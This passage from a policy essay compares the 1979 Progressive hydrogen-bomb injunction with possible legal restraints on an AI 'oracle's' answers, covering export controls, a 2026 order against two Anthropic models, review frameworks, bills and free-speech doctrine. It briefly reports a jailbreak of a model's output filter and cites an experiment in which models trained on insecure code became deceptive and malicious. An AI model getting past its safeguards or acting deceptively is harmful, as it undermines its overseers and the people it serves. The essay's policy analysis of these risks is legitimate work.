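Both sides submitted their evidence as affidavits, or sworn written statements. Warren held no hearing at which lawyers could question the experts. He also declined to appoint an independent panel of experts, saying it would merely add more opinions. That May, the magazine published *The United States vs. The Progressive*, which included excerpts from the affidavits.

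The government's leading scientific witness was the physicist Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored his article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe wrote that Morland's manuscript, despite some errors, described the essential design and operation of the weapon, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew these concepts. Other government witnesses argued that many designs were possible and that earlier publications had mixed correct hints with wrong ones. In their view, Morland's contribution was to select the correct ideas and put them together.

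The defence scientists replied that this took no special ability. Postol argued that any competent physicist could reach the same conclusions from the text and diagram of an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb. Another defence witness thought the work would take hours, not years. The magazine also had supporters inside the Livermore weapons laboratory, including Ray Kidder, who had once had extensive responsibilities for designing hydrogen bombs. His evidence mattered because the other defence scientists had no direct knowledge of weapon design.

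The affidavits alone could not settle how hard the secret was to find, because both groups could easily have misjudged what an outsider might deduce. One defence witness observed that people who work with secret information may struggle to tell what the open literature reveals. Postol had already read Morland's draft when he explained how to derive its contents, and a solution looks easier to someone who knows it. Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. But Morland, who knew much less physics than they did, produced a description that alarmed the weapons laboratories.

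In its evidence, the government also confirmed the secret it was trying to protect. DeVolpi and his colleagues could not tell from public sources whether Morland's diagrams resembled a real warhead, but the government then stated in public affidavits that his description was essentially correct. Three of them and Postol pointed this out in an April letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. His staff forwarded the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. A government that sued to suppress an oracle's answer would have the same problem, because rivals would learn from the lawsuit that the answer was worth having.

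### Secrecy in the courtroom

On 14 March Warren issued an order protecting sensitive material in the court's files. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances so that they could read it. Morland and the editors refused, because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. The lawyers therefore learned things about the case that they could not tell their clients.

The government also censored the defence's scientific evidence. According to the magazine, it suppressed a large part of Kidder's testimony and put that part in the court's secret file. Censors deleted the name of a topic from another affidavit. The witness said the topic appeared in every textbook on thermodynamics or statistical mechanics. Five university physicists who signed statements for the defence could not legally read the article. The Justice Department had refused clearances to three of them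 before the March hearing, and the other two refused on principle to accept one.

When the magazine later asked Warren to lift the injunction, he heard the arguments behind closed doors. His written answer was also secret, and the defendants could not read it at the time, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The dispute was largely about whether Morland's ideas were already public. Morland was the person best placed to show where he had found each one, but he could not see much of the evidence against him.

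A customer who wanted to challenge an oracle's refusal would be in a similar position. To argue that the answer was harmless or already in print, the customer would need to know what it was.

### Reports on the open shelves

After the injunction, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a secret report on weapons development in the public part of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified two such reports from the 1950s, which had been open to visitors for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained the ideas the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine also cited press articles published since March that touched on the same ideas. It asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public.

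Warren refused on 15 June. He relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and held that accidental release did not count. The library had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the mistake. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had already read them. He dismissed the recent articles as too speculative and general to compare with Morland's.

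This makes "public" depend on what officials intended. A foreign scientist who had copied the reports would have learned the same things if the government had published them deliberately, and delaying the magazine's article another six months would have made no difference to him. An AI company could have particular difficulty with the rule, because if its training material included a document that the government had released by mistake, nothing in the document would show that its contents were still legally secret.

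Warren's distinction between a guess and an authoritative statement is stronger. An official report spares its readers the work of finding out whether a rumour is true, which Soviet scientists had to do with the intelligence from their spies. But an oracle with a long record of being right could turn guesses into something close to official statements. Its customers would trust its account of a hydrogen bomb even if it had assembled that account entirely from speculation in old magazines.

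### How the secret came out

The magazine appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago. That court and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the case, so the judges did not hear the appeal until mid-September. By then the government was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The press, which had been cautious in March, had turned against the government. The *New York Times* had first called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but by 25 March its editors thought the government had failed to prove its case.

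Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, ended the case. He collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby and had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The first entry that the Energy Department classified would win. In August, without having seen Morland's article, he wrote to Senator Charles Percy to show how much an amateur could work out, and included a design of his own. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

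The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained a court order forbidding the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, to print it. That newspaper had already defied the department in June by printing the physicists' letter to Glenn. On 16 September another small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not under a court order, published Hansen's letter. The government then dropped its cases against both *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*, saying that the letter had revealed the secret.

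Norman Stockwell, the magazine's publisher, recalls that Morland's article was the cover story in November. A month later Morland printed corrections based on one of the library reports and Hansen's letter. The magazine ended up publishing a more accurate description than the one the government had tried to keep secret. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

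The court orders delayed the article by about six months, which DeVolpi and colleagues called the longest prior restraint on a publication in American history. The lawsuit also brought out much of the other material by sending researchers to the library and giving Hansen a reason to write. Specialists dispute whether any further country has since built a true hydrogen bomb, so the harm Warren feared has not clearly happened. That does not prove the risk was negligible in 1979, when nobody could know which governments would try to build one.

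### Questions the courts left open

No other court has to follow Warren's opinion, because it was a trial court's preliminary ruling. The appeals court cancelled the injunction because the government had withdrawn, without deciding whether Warren had been right. Later judges can still adopt his reasoning if they find it persuasive, so the opinion provides precedent for later decisions, as Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry states, only in a loose sense.

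No higher court has therefore decided whether Congress may make secret what a private citizen deduces from public sources, whether a prior restraint can rest on likely rather than certain harm, or whether technical information deserves less protection than other speech. Committees in both houses of Congress examined the doctrine that information can be "classified at birth" and left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged. By dropping the case, the government avoided a judgment that might have struck down the doctrine.

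The case has some practical weight. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote in September 1979 that the order against publication had operated for six months and that other administrations could use it as a precedent, regardless of how the case had ended. The government got a restraining order within a day of telling a judge that the subject was the hydrogen bomb. An administration that made a similar claim about an oracle's answer might get an order just as quickly, and the answer might be obsolete before an appeal was over.

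### Restraining an oracle

Warren broadly accepted that public facts can become Restricted Data when combined, and his reasoning would apply to a machine's synthesis as well as a person's. He also stressed that Morland had needed skill to recognise relevant information and ask the right questions. An oracle supplies that skill to customers who have none, so its answer may add even more to what they could have found alone.

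Once many people have such systems, however, their ability to combine public facts weakens the case for restraint. The magazine argued that any diligent seeker could find its information, which is much easier to believe if anyone can download a model and ask it to combine the facts. A court could even test the claim on an open-weight model, whereas Warren had only scientists' opinions about what a physicist might deduce. The government would object that each successful test created another copy of the secret.

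Warren's order would also be hard to adapt, because it covered particular passages in a manuscript that already existed.

| | *The Progressive* | An oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the order forbids | Disclosing the secret parts of one manuscript | Giving any answer that conveys the same ideas, in any wording |
| Whom it binds | The magazine, its editors, the writer and their staff | One operator, but not its rivals |
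| Existing copies | A small number, which the magazine had to account for | As many as customers have saved, and a new one whenever someone asks again |
| Time for officials to act | Nine days from receiving the draft to filing the lawsuit | Seconds, unless the operator holds answers back |

In 1979 the government needed a separate order for each publisher, and it lost when a newspaper it had not sued printed the material first. With several oracles on the market, officials would have to identify each one that could give the answer and sue its operator. An open-weight model would have no operator to sue once people had downloaded it.

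A judge could write a broader order that forbade an operator to explain an idea to anyone. If the order described the idea precisely, the judge would have to seal the order, and the operator's engineers would probably need clearances to read it. A vague order would be easier to overturn on appeal, because it would restrain far more speech than the government had shown to be dangerous. Warren did not face this problem because the government could mark the exact lines it wanted removed from the article.

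### Whether unequal errors justify too much

Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes would transfer to other dangers more easily than the rest of his ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested to him that research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish. A government could make the same argument about a pathogen, a cipher, or an oracle's plan for building a better oracle.

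The weakness of the argument is easier to see in symbols. Let *q* be the amount by which publication increases the chance of a catastrophe, *D* the harm the catastrophe would do and *S* the harm of suppressing the speech. Restraint prevents more harm than it causes if:

*q* × *D* > *S*

Warren compared *D* with *S* and paid much less attention to *q*. If *D* is the destruction of humanity, and a judge treats that as worse than any amount of censorship, the condition holds for every *q* above zero. Anyone who described a terrible enough outcome that nobody could completely rule out would then be entitled to an injunction. At the first hearing, Warren said he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. He later acknowledged that making a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial capacity. Uganda had nothing close to that, so *q* in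 his example was practically zero.

Governments do not apply this reasoning to their own projects. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. They concluded it would not and went ahead. A judge who applied the argument from unequal errors without considering how likely the disaster was would have had to stop the test.

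The value of *q* also depends on what would happen anyway. Suppose again that publishing an answer adds one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills ten million people, and that someone else will reveal the answer in six months. Restraint would then save about 500 lives on average, and a judge might reasonably grant it. If the added chance were one in a billion, the figure would be 0.005 lives. Government officials told Warren that publication would "substantially" increase the risk that more countries would get the weapon, but that word does not help a judge tell these cases apart.

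Warren had limits in mind. The weapon certainly worked, the government wanted to remove only technical passages, and he believed the public debate could go on without them. His point about reversibility is sound, but it is a better justification for a short pause while experts examine the evidence than for six months of silence, particularly when the experts disagree and nobody is allowed to cross-examine them. Warren remarked that wise and patriotic people held opposite opinions on the issues, then decided the matter on the argument from unequal errors.

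The argument also assumes that only one of the two mistakes can kill people. That was reasonable for *The Progressive*, since withholding a warhead diagram was unlikely to kill any reader. But the assumption would fail for an oracle's answer that contained a treatment, because patients could die before a later ruling allowed its publication.

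## Legal powers over an AI's answers and the conflicts they cause

The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* relied on a statute that covers only nuclear data. Many of the most dangerous answers an oracle could give would concern pathogens, software or ciphers, and a government that wanted to suppress them would need other powers. The United States has several, and in June 2026 it used one of them against two AI models.

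### Powers beyond nuclear data

Classification by executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. If the Defense Department hired an oracle's operator to search foreign software for flaws, officials could classify the answers, and the contract would require the operator's staff to protect them. If a bank asked the same oracle the same question, the order would not cover the answer. The government could offer to buy the bank's answer and then classify it, but the bank could refuse, and the oracle could still give the answer to other customers.

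The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who obey can claim compensation, and those who don't can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. In the early 2020s about 6,000 of these orders were in force. The computer scientist George Davida received one in 1978 after he applied for a patent on an encryption device, but the government withdrew it within months after his university in Wisconsin protested.

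The Invention Secrecy Act would do little about an oracle because it takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. Nobody planning an attack would apply, and a customer who learned of a software flaw would have nothing to patent. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor, so an answer the oracle worked out alone may not qualify for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act partly closes this gap for nuclear work by requiring inventors who do not apply for a patent to report the invention to the government within 180 days. Congress could place a similar duty on an oracle's operator, which keeps logs, but the operator would first have to notice that an answer contained an invention.

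Export controls can apply before an answer leaves the operator's server. The Commerce Department lists goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send to particular countries. "Technology" includes information, such as how to make a controlled product. Giving this information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A company may therefore need a licence before one of its own foreign engineers can read a document. The Energy Department similarly requires Americans to get permission before sharing certain nuclear technology with foreigners.

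Export controls don't stop an American from receiving an oracle's answer. The Commerce Department's rules also generally exempt unclassified information that is already public, so an American customer could usually exempt an answer by posting it online.

Suppose that a privately owned oracle discovers a new way to break a common cipher. Each power would apply only in some situations:

| Situation | Executive order | Invention Secrecy Act | Export controls |
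|---|---|---|---|
| A defence agency commissions the answer | Officials can classify it | No effect without a patent application | Apply if the answer goes to a foreign national |
| An American customer receives it and tells nobody | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The customer applies for a patent | No effect | The Patent Office can order secrecy | Apply if the customer shares it with a foreign national |
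| A foreign engineer in the United States asks for it | No effect | No effect | The operator may need a licence |
| An American customer posts it online | No effect | Forbidden only if a secrecy order already exists | Usually no effect afterwards |

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear data secret no matter who holds it, but none of these powers does the same for an AI's answers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

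On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are versions of the same underlying system with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

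CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Anthropic did so anyway because it had no way to apply a nationality rule at the time. Checking individual subscribers would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that an internal tool or automated program might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without anyone choosing to.

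The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's output filter, that essentially involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said testers had attacked the filter for thousands of hours before release without finding a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests, though it expected that someone eventually would.

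Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders could test its claim about other models by giving those models the same software. If the claim is right, the order kept very little from anyone. Restricting access by nationality was also an odd response to a faulty filter, because if Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, an American who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it.

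Access returned in stages. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), Anthropic announced on 26 June that the government would let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, while talks continued about public access to Fable 5. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the whole shutdown at nineteen days, so it ended on about 1 July.

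In June 2026 the government sent one letter to stop every answer from two Anthropic models, including answers about cooking and tax returns, whereas in 1979 it had needed nine days and a judge to stop one article. Anthropic complied at once, so no judge examined the government's reasons. The company had already quarrelled with the administration by refusing to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts. This doesn't show that the June order was a punishment, but outsiders could not rule that out because the government kept its reasons secret.

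### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Also in June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for these reviews, which the White House finished by early August and decided not to publish. Developers do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results.

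The process is formally voluntary. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, says an executive order cannot create new penalties or licences unless it carries out a law that Congress has already passed. She thinks companies comply because resisting would probably be worse for them, and the June shutdown had just shown them what the government could do. Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published on 13 October. The framework was still secret then, and it was unclear which models it covered.

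The government influenced who could use a new model before finishing the framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks, at first only to approved customers. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had approval by early August and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, because a small company or university that was left out would not know how to qualify.

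The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking the government to publish the framework, and another advocacy group, Protect Democracy, has gone to court over the secrecy. Defenders reply that the review methods must stay confidential. A columnist at Semafor makes a good case for this. He thinks the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government early notice of what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, information any government would want to keep private. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so publishing the framework might reveal very little. But if he is right, the public should not take a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

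OpenAI submitted its model GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive, according to CBS News. His opinion is weak evidence that the reviews work, since the company benefits from saying its model was reviewed.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. The bill would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems at the national laboratories. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, and the programme would end after seven years, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs,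 Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

According to Deseret News (2026), the bill counts generating "restricted data" as an "AI nuclear incident". It also counts help that would probably serve to develop a nuclear weapon unlawfully, and "scheming behavior" involving weapons or nuclear facilities. The bill borrows the term "restricted data" from the Atomic Energy Act. If the term keeps its usual legal meaning, a model could cause an incident by working out something secret from public physics, even if nobody misused the answer.

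The bill seems to borrow little else, since its sponsors describe testing and reporting but mention no new category of secrets and no power to block a model's release. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the programme was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that lawmakers would discuss those later. The bill would still help with a problem in the earlier enrichment example, because the laboratories have people who are legally allowed to judge whether an answer is a nuclear secret.

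The programme would cover developers that have spent at least $2 billion on AI in five years or, Deseret News reports, used an enormous amount of computing power for training. Caprio argued that testing the largest companies would in effect test smaller ones, because companies such as DeepSeek in China train their models on the answers of American models. That reasoning is doubtful, because a model trained this way may learn the other model's abilities without learning to refuse.

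As of late July, the bill was before the House science committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Broader bills were competing with it. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code and training data on request. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks and accounts for the probability of each, which Judge Warren largely failed to do in 1979. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours and create a public register of the largest ones, but officials could act only on large events.

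### Whose speech an answer is

The First Amendment may protect an oracle's answer, but it is unclear whose right to speak it would protect. The nearest precedent is a case about computer code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching his own work, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed that his source code was speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Like *The Progressive*, Bernstein won in practice without a ruling that binds later courts.

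Mark and Scher apply *Bernstein* to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train a model, because engineers read and discuss them much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. They think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, which nobody can read as an argument. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and write that the appeals court declined to protect object code. But the court left that question open, so *Bernstein* supports their view of algorithms better than their view of weights.

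When they consider a model's answers, Mark and Scher treat the AI as a tool that amplifies its user's speech, as money amplifies a speaker in an election campaign. This makes sense when someone asks a chatbot to improve a letter, because the person already has something to say. It fits an oracle less well, because someone who asks how a disease spreads doesn't yet know the answer and so isn't expressing it. The operator isn't clearly the speaker either, since nobody at the company chose the words or has read them.

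The strongest argument that the First Amendment protects an oracle's answers rests on the reader's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send the Post Office a written request before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the readers' rights, even though the foreign authors had no rights under the American constitution. An oracle's customer could argue that its answers deserve the same protection even if a machine has no rights.

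The best reply is that readers' rights have always concerned something that a person meant to communicate. Mark and Scher use the analogy of a falling tree, which does not become a speaker just because someone hears it. The law professor Peter Salib goes further and argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. Courts justify corporations' speech rights by pointing to the people who make up a corporation, and an AI model contains no people.

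Nuclear history offers little guidance on whether an AI's answers count as its operator's speech, because Morland wrote his own article. An operator ordered by the government to withhold an answer would have a weaker free-speech claim than Morland did, but a customer who wanted to repeat an answer they had already received would have a claim much like his. The government would therefore have a better chance in court if it regulated the delivery of answers than if it tried to silence people who had read them.

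### Restraining research and licensing a release

Congress could restrict AI research itself, as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear research, or it could require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Mark and Scher favour strong limits on dangerous AI but conclude that restricting research would be hard to defend in court. A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet Justice Stewart's strict test of certain and immediate harm. In 1979 officials could point to hydrogen bombs that had already exploded, but no comparable demonstration exists for AI, and a judge might regard the danger as speculation.

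They think a licensing system would be easier to defend. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the rules set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to a judge, and make the government justify each refusal. Courts have also often let governments regulate what software does, even when it contains speech. In 2008 a federal court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech.

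Licensing also has a nuclear precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate one, and these requirements rarely raise questions about speech because they regulate a physical facility. An oracle, however, produces only answers, so a rule that forbids it to explain how to make a pathogen regulates the content of words. Courts usually allow such rules only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

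Mark and Scher accept that this demanding test might apply, but they think a licensing law could pass it. They rely on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let the government stop an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The decision helps their case less than they suggest. It would support a ban on answering known terrorists better than a ban on answering everyone, because the group intended to work directly with the designated organisations, while most of an oracle's customers are unknown to the government and have no connection with terrorism.

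Critics also argue that safety tests could become a form of censorship. Developers do not fully understand how training changes a model. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A licence that forced a company to retrain its oracle might therefore unintentionally change its answers about politics or medicine. Mark and Scher expect better techniques to reduce this problem. A government could avoid most of it by requiring an output filter for a few named subjects instead of retraining.

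The framework under Executive Order 14409 lacks most of the four safeguards. Its standards are secret, and De Mooy finds no clear rule about when the 30 days begin, when officials may extend them or what happens when they run out. But because the process is voluntary, a company that objects would have trouble persuading a judge that the government had restrained anything.

### Rules that developers cannot see

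Companies need to know a rule to obey it. De Mooy argues that the government could publish the conditions that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Regulators published the encryption key length or processor performance above which a product needed a licence, and kept their assessment methods classified. An equivalent rule for AI might require a review above a certain level of automated hacking ability. De Mooy also wants each review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons.

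The main argument against publishing a threshold is that developers would design their models to fall just below it. De Mooy partly concedes this for computing power, which several laws and bills use as a threshold. Her examples include 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in an American bill and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A developer can train a model with slightly less than the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with little computing power. She would use such a number only to decide which models to examine more closely.

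The nuclear system also keeps its detailed guides secret, but most people who need one already have clearances. An AI developer could ask to have a few employees cleared to read the framework, but its customers and smaller competitors still could not read it. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor, so the largest companies may know rules that others have to guess.

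De Mooy also proposes that a company should be free to release its model if the government misses its deadline. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing. The rule is a reasonable default for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the June order showed that the company can withdraw such a model within hours. It would be much riskier for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

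### Whether Congress has to act first

Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency now has the power to license advanced AI models or classify AI research. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Two years later it ruled that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a judge would almost certainly treat AI regulation as a major question.

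Presidents have tried to use older laws instead. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct the supply of materials needed for defence. Mark and Scher think that the law is meant to increase supplies, not restrict them, and that it would not support a ban on releasing a model. Nobody tested the question in court before the order was revoked. Some members of Congress have also doubted that the government's powers are sufficient. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that did not pass, included a finding that the government "may lack authorities" to respond adequately to extreme risks from advanced models.

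The opposing argument is that the country can't wait for Congress, which often legislates only after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Courts have traditionally allowed presidents more freedom in foreign affairs and defence than in domestic regulation. The export control order also had a basis in existing law, although Congress probably was not thinking of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users when it wrote that law.

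The nuclear case supports the demand for a statute. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, and that specific law helped the government win its injunction in 1979. A government that restricted an oracle's answers without such a law would lack that advantage.

The system would still be slow after a law passed. Before an agency can issue an important rule, the White House may take 90 days to review the draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. If both reviews took the full 90 days, the process would last seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Open-weight models might match the best closed ones sooner than that, so a rule about a particular ability could arrive after anyone could download a model with that ability. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that Congress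 exempt an AI agency from the White House reviews. Emergency rules and rules about military or foreign affairs can already skip the public comment period.

### Secret evidence in court

If an operator did challenge an order, the government might refuse to show its evidence, because a trial can reveal more than the original leak. Mark and Scher attribute the small number of prosecutions over nuclear secrets partly to this problem. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American whom the FBI arrested in 2008, had given an Israeli agent documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors did not charge him under the Atomic Energy Act. In criminal trials, a special law lets judges approve summaries in place of secret documents, but operators challenging an order in a civil case cannot rely on it.

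An operator challenging an export control order would face a further obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally exempts these decisions from the ordinary law that lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The operator could still argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the government's powers, but it would be harder to win by showing that officials had misjudged the facts.

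The arrangement in *The Progressive*, where lawyers with clearances read evidence that their clients could not see, would work less well for an oracle. Morland did not need the government's evidence to write his article, but an operator needs to know how someone got past its filter, because nobody else can repair it. Anthropic said that in June the government gave it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. If the weakness had been serious, keeping the details from the company's engineers would have left it open in every other copy of the model.

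If the government fears that a company would leak the evidence or dispute it in public, a court could order the company to restrict it to a few engineers, as courts often do with trade secrets. De Mooy suggests that any review should include at least a written explanation with narrow redactions and an appeal to an authority other than the one that made the decision.

### Foreign customers and employees

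The best evidence from nuclear history for restricting foreigners is Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. Barring foreign employees from that work would have stopped him.

The Manhattan Project also provides the best evidence against a rule based on nationality, which would have excluded Enrico Fermi and admitted the Soviet spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. Fermi was an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while Hall and Greenglass were Americans.

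The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have worked on the filter that worried the government. Foreign governments also help test these systems. Anthropic said that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, along with the US government and private organisations. Conner lists as an open question whether the new framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the public would lose testers that are independent of the US government.

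A foreign customer in the United States has First Amendment rights, but one living abroad generally does not. The government could therefore restrict answers to customers in other countries with much less risk of losing in court. This would cost American companies some business, since those customers could turn to a foreign oracle, whose operator might give them the answer without any filter.

### Federal and state law

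State governments also regulate AI. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Developers argue that they cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules for one product, and a single oracle serves customers in every state. Supporters of state laws reply that the federal government has offered only a voluntary process with secret standards, so removing state rules would leave the public with less protection.

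In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a section on pre-emption (federal law overriding state law).

Courts have ruled several times on how the federal and state governments share authority over nuclear power. California refused to approve new nuclear plants until the federal government had found a way to dispose of their waste. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the state's concern was cost, but said that only the federal government could regulate the plants' safety. If Congress gave a federal agency the same exclusive authority over the safety of AI models, California probably could not add its own limits on dangerous answers.

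Currently, a state could require an operator to report an incident that federal officials wanted to keep secret. If the report would disclose Restricted Data, federal law would override the state's requirement. If it concerned a pathogen or a software flaw, the operator would have no clear legal reason to refuse under a voluntary framework, and might have to choose between breaking state law and angering the officials who review its next model.

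Even a strong federal law might not prevent lawsuits under state law. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, became contaminated in 1974. A jury later awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar such awards. By the same reasoning, victims of an attack might be able to sue the operator of an oracle that had explained how to carry it out, even if a federal agency had approved the model.

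## How tiered access to an oracle's answers could work

Apart from those on nuclear data and exports, few American laws determine which customers may receive which of an oracle's answers. AI companies have begun to decide this themselves, giving vetted customers answers that they withhold from the public. Their rules already resemble the nuclear clearance system in some ways, and an oracle's operator could copy more of it.

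### A tool without its design

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name in AI. A developer keeps its model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled interface, instead of releasing it for download. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The developer needs rules about who may use the system and for what. It also has to stop users from modifying or copying the model, because anyone with their own copy could remove the rules. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI approved some uses, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

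Shevlane argued that tiered access works better than choosing which information to publish. He thought that publishing too little about a dangerous technology leaves people unable to use it, and that publishing enough for them to use it well also lets them misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Developers also cannot take information back once they publish it, and people easily pass it on.

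Structured access protects the oracle's model, because customers use it as a tool without ever holding a copy. But each answer they receive is information, and it has the weaknesses that Shevlane found in published information. Once a customer has read an answer, the operator cannot take it back, even by closing the customer's account.

The operator can reduce this problem by doing the work itself and delivering only the result. For example, a company could receive a repaired program instead of an explanation of the flaw. Shevlane mentions sniffer dogs, which can signal that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. A bare result doesn't help a customer who needs to understand the answer, as most researchers do.

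### Six steps from question to answer

An operator could build a procedure for sensitive answers from the parts of the nuclear system.

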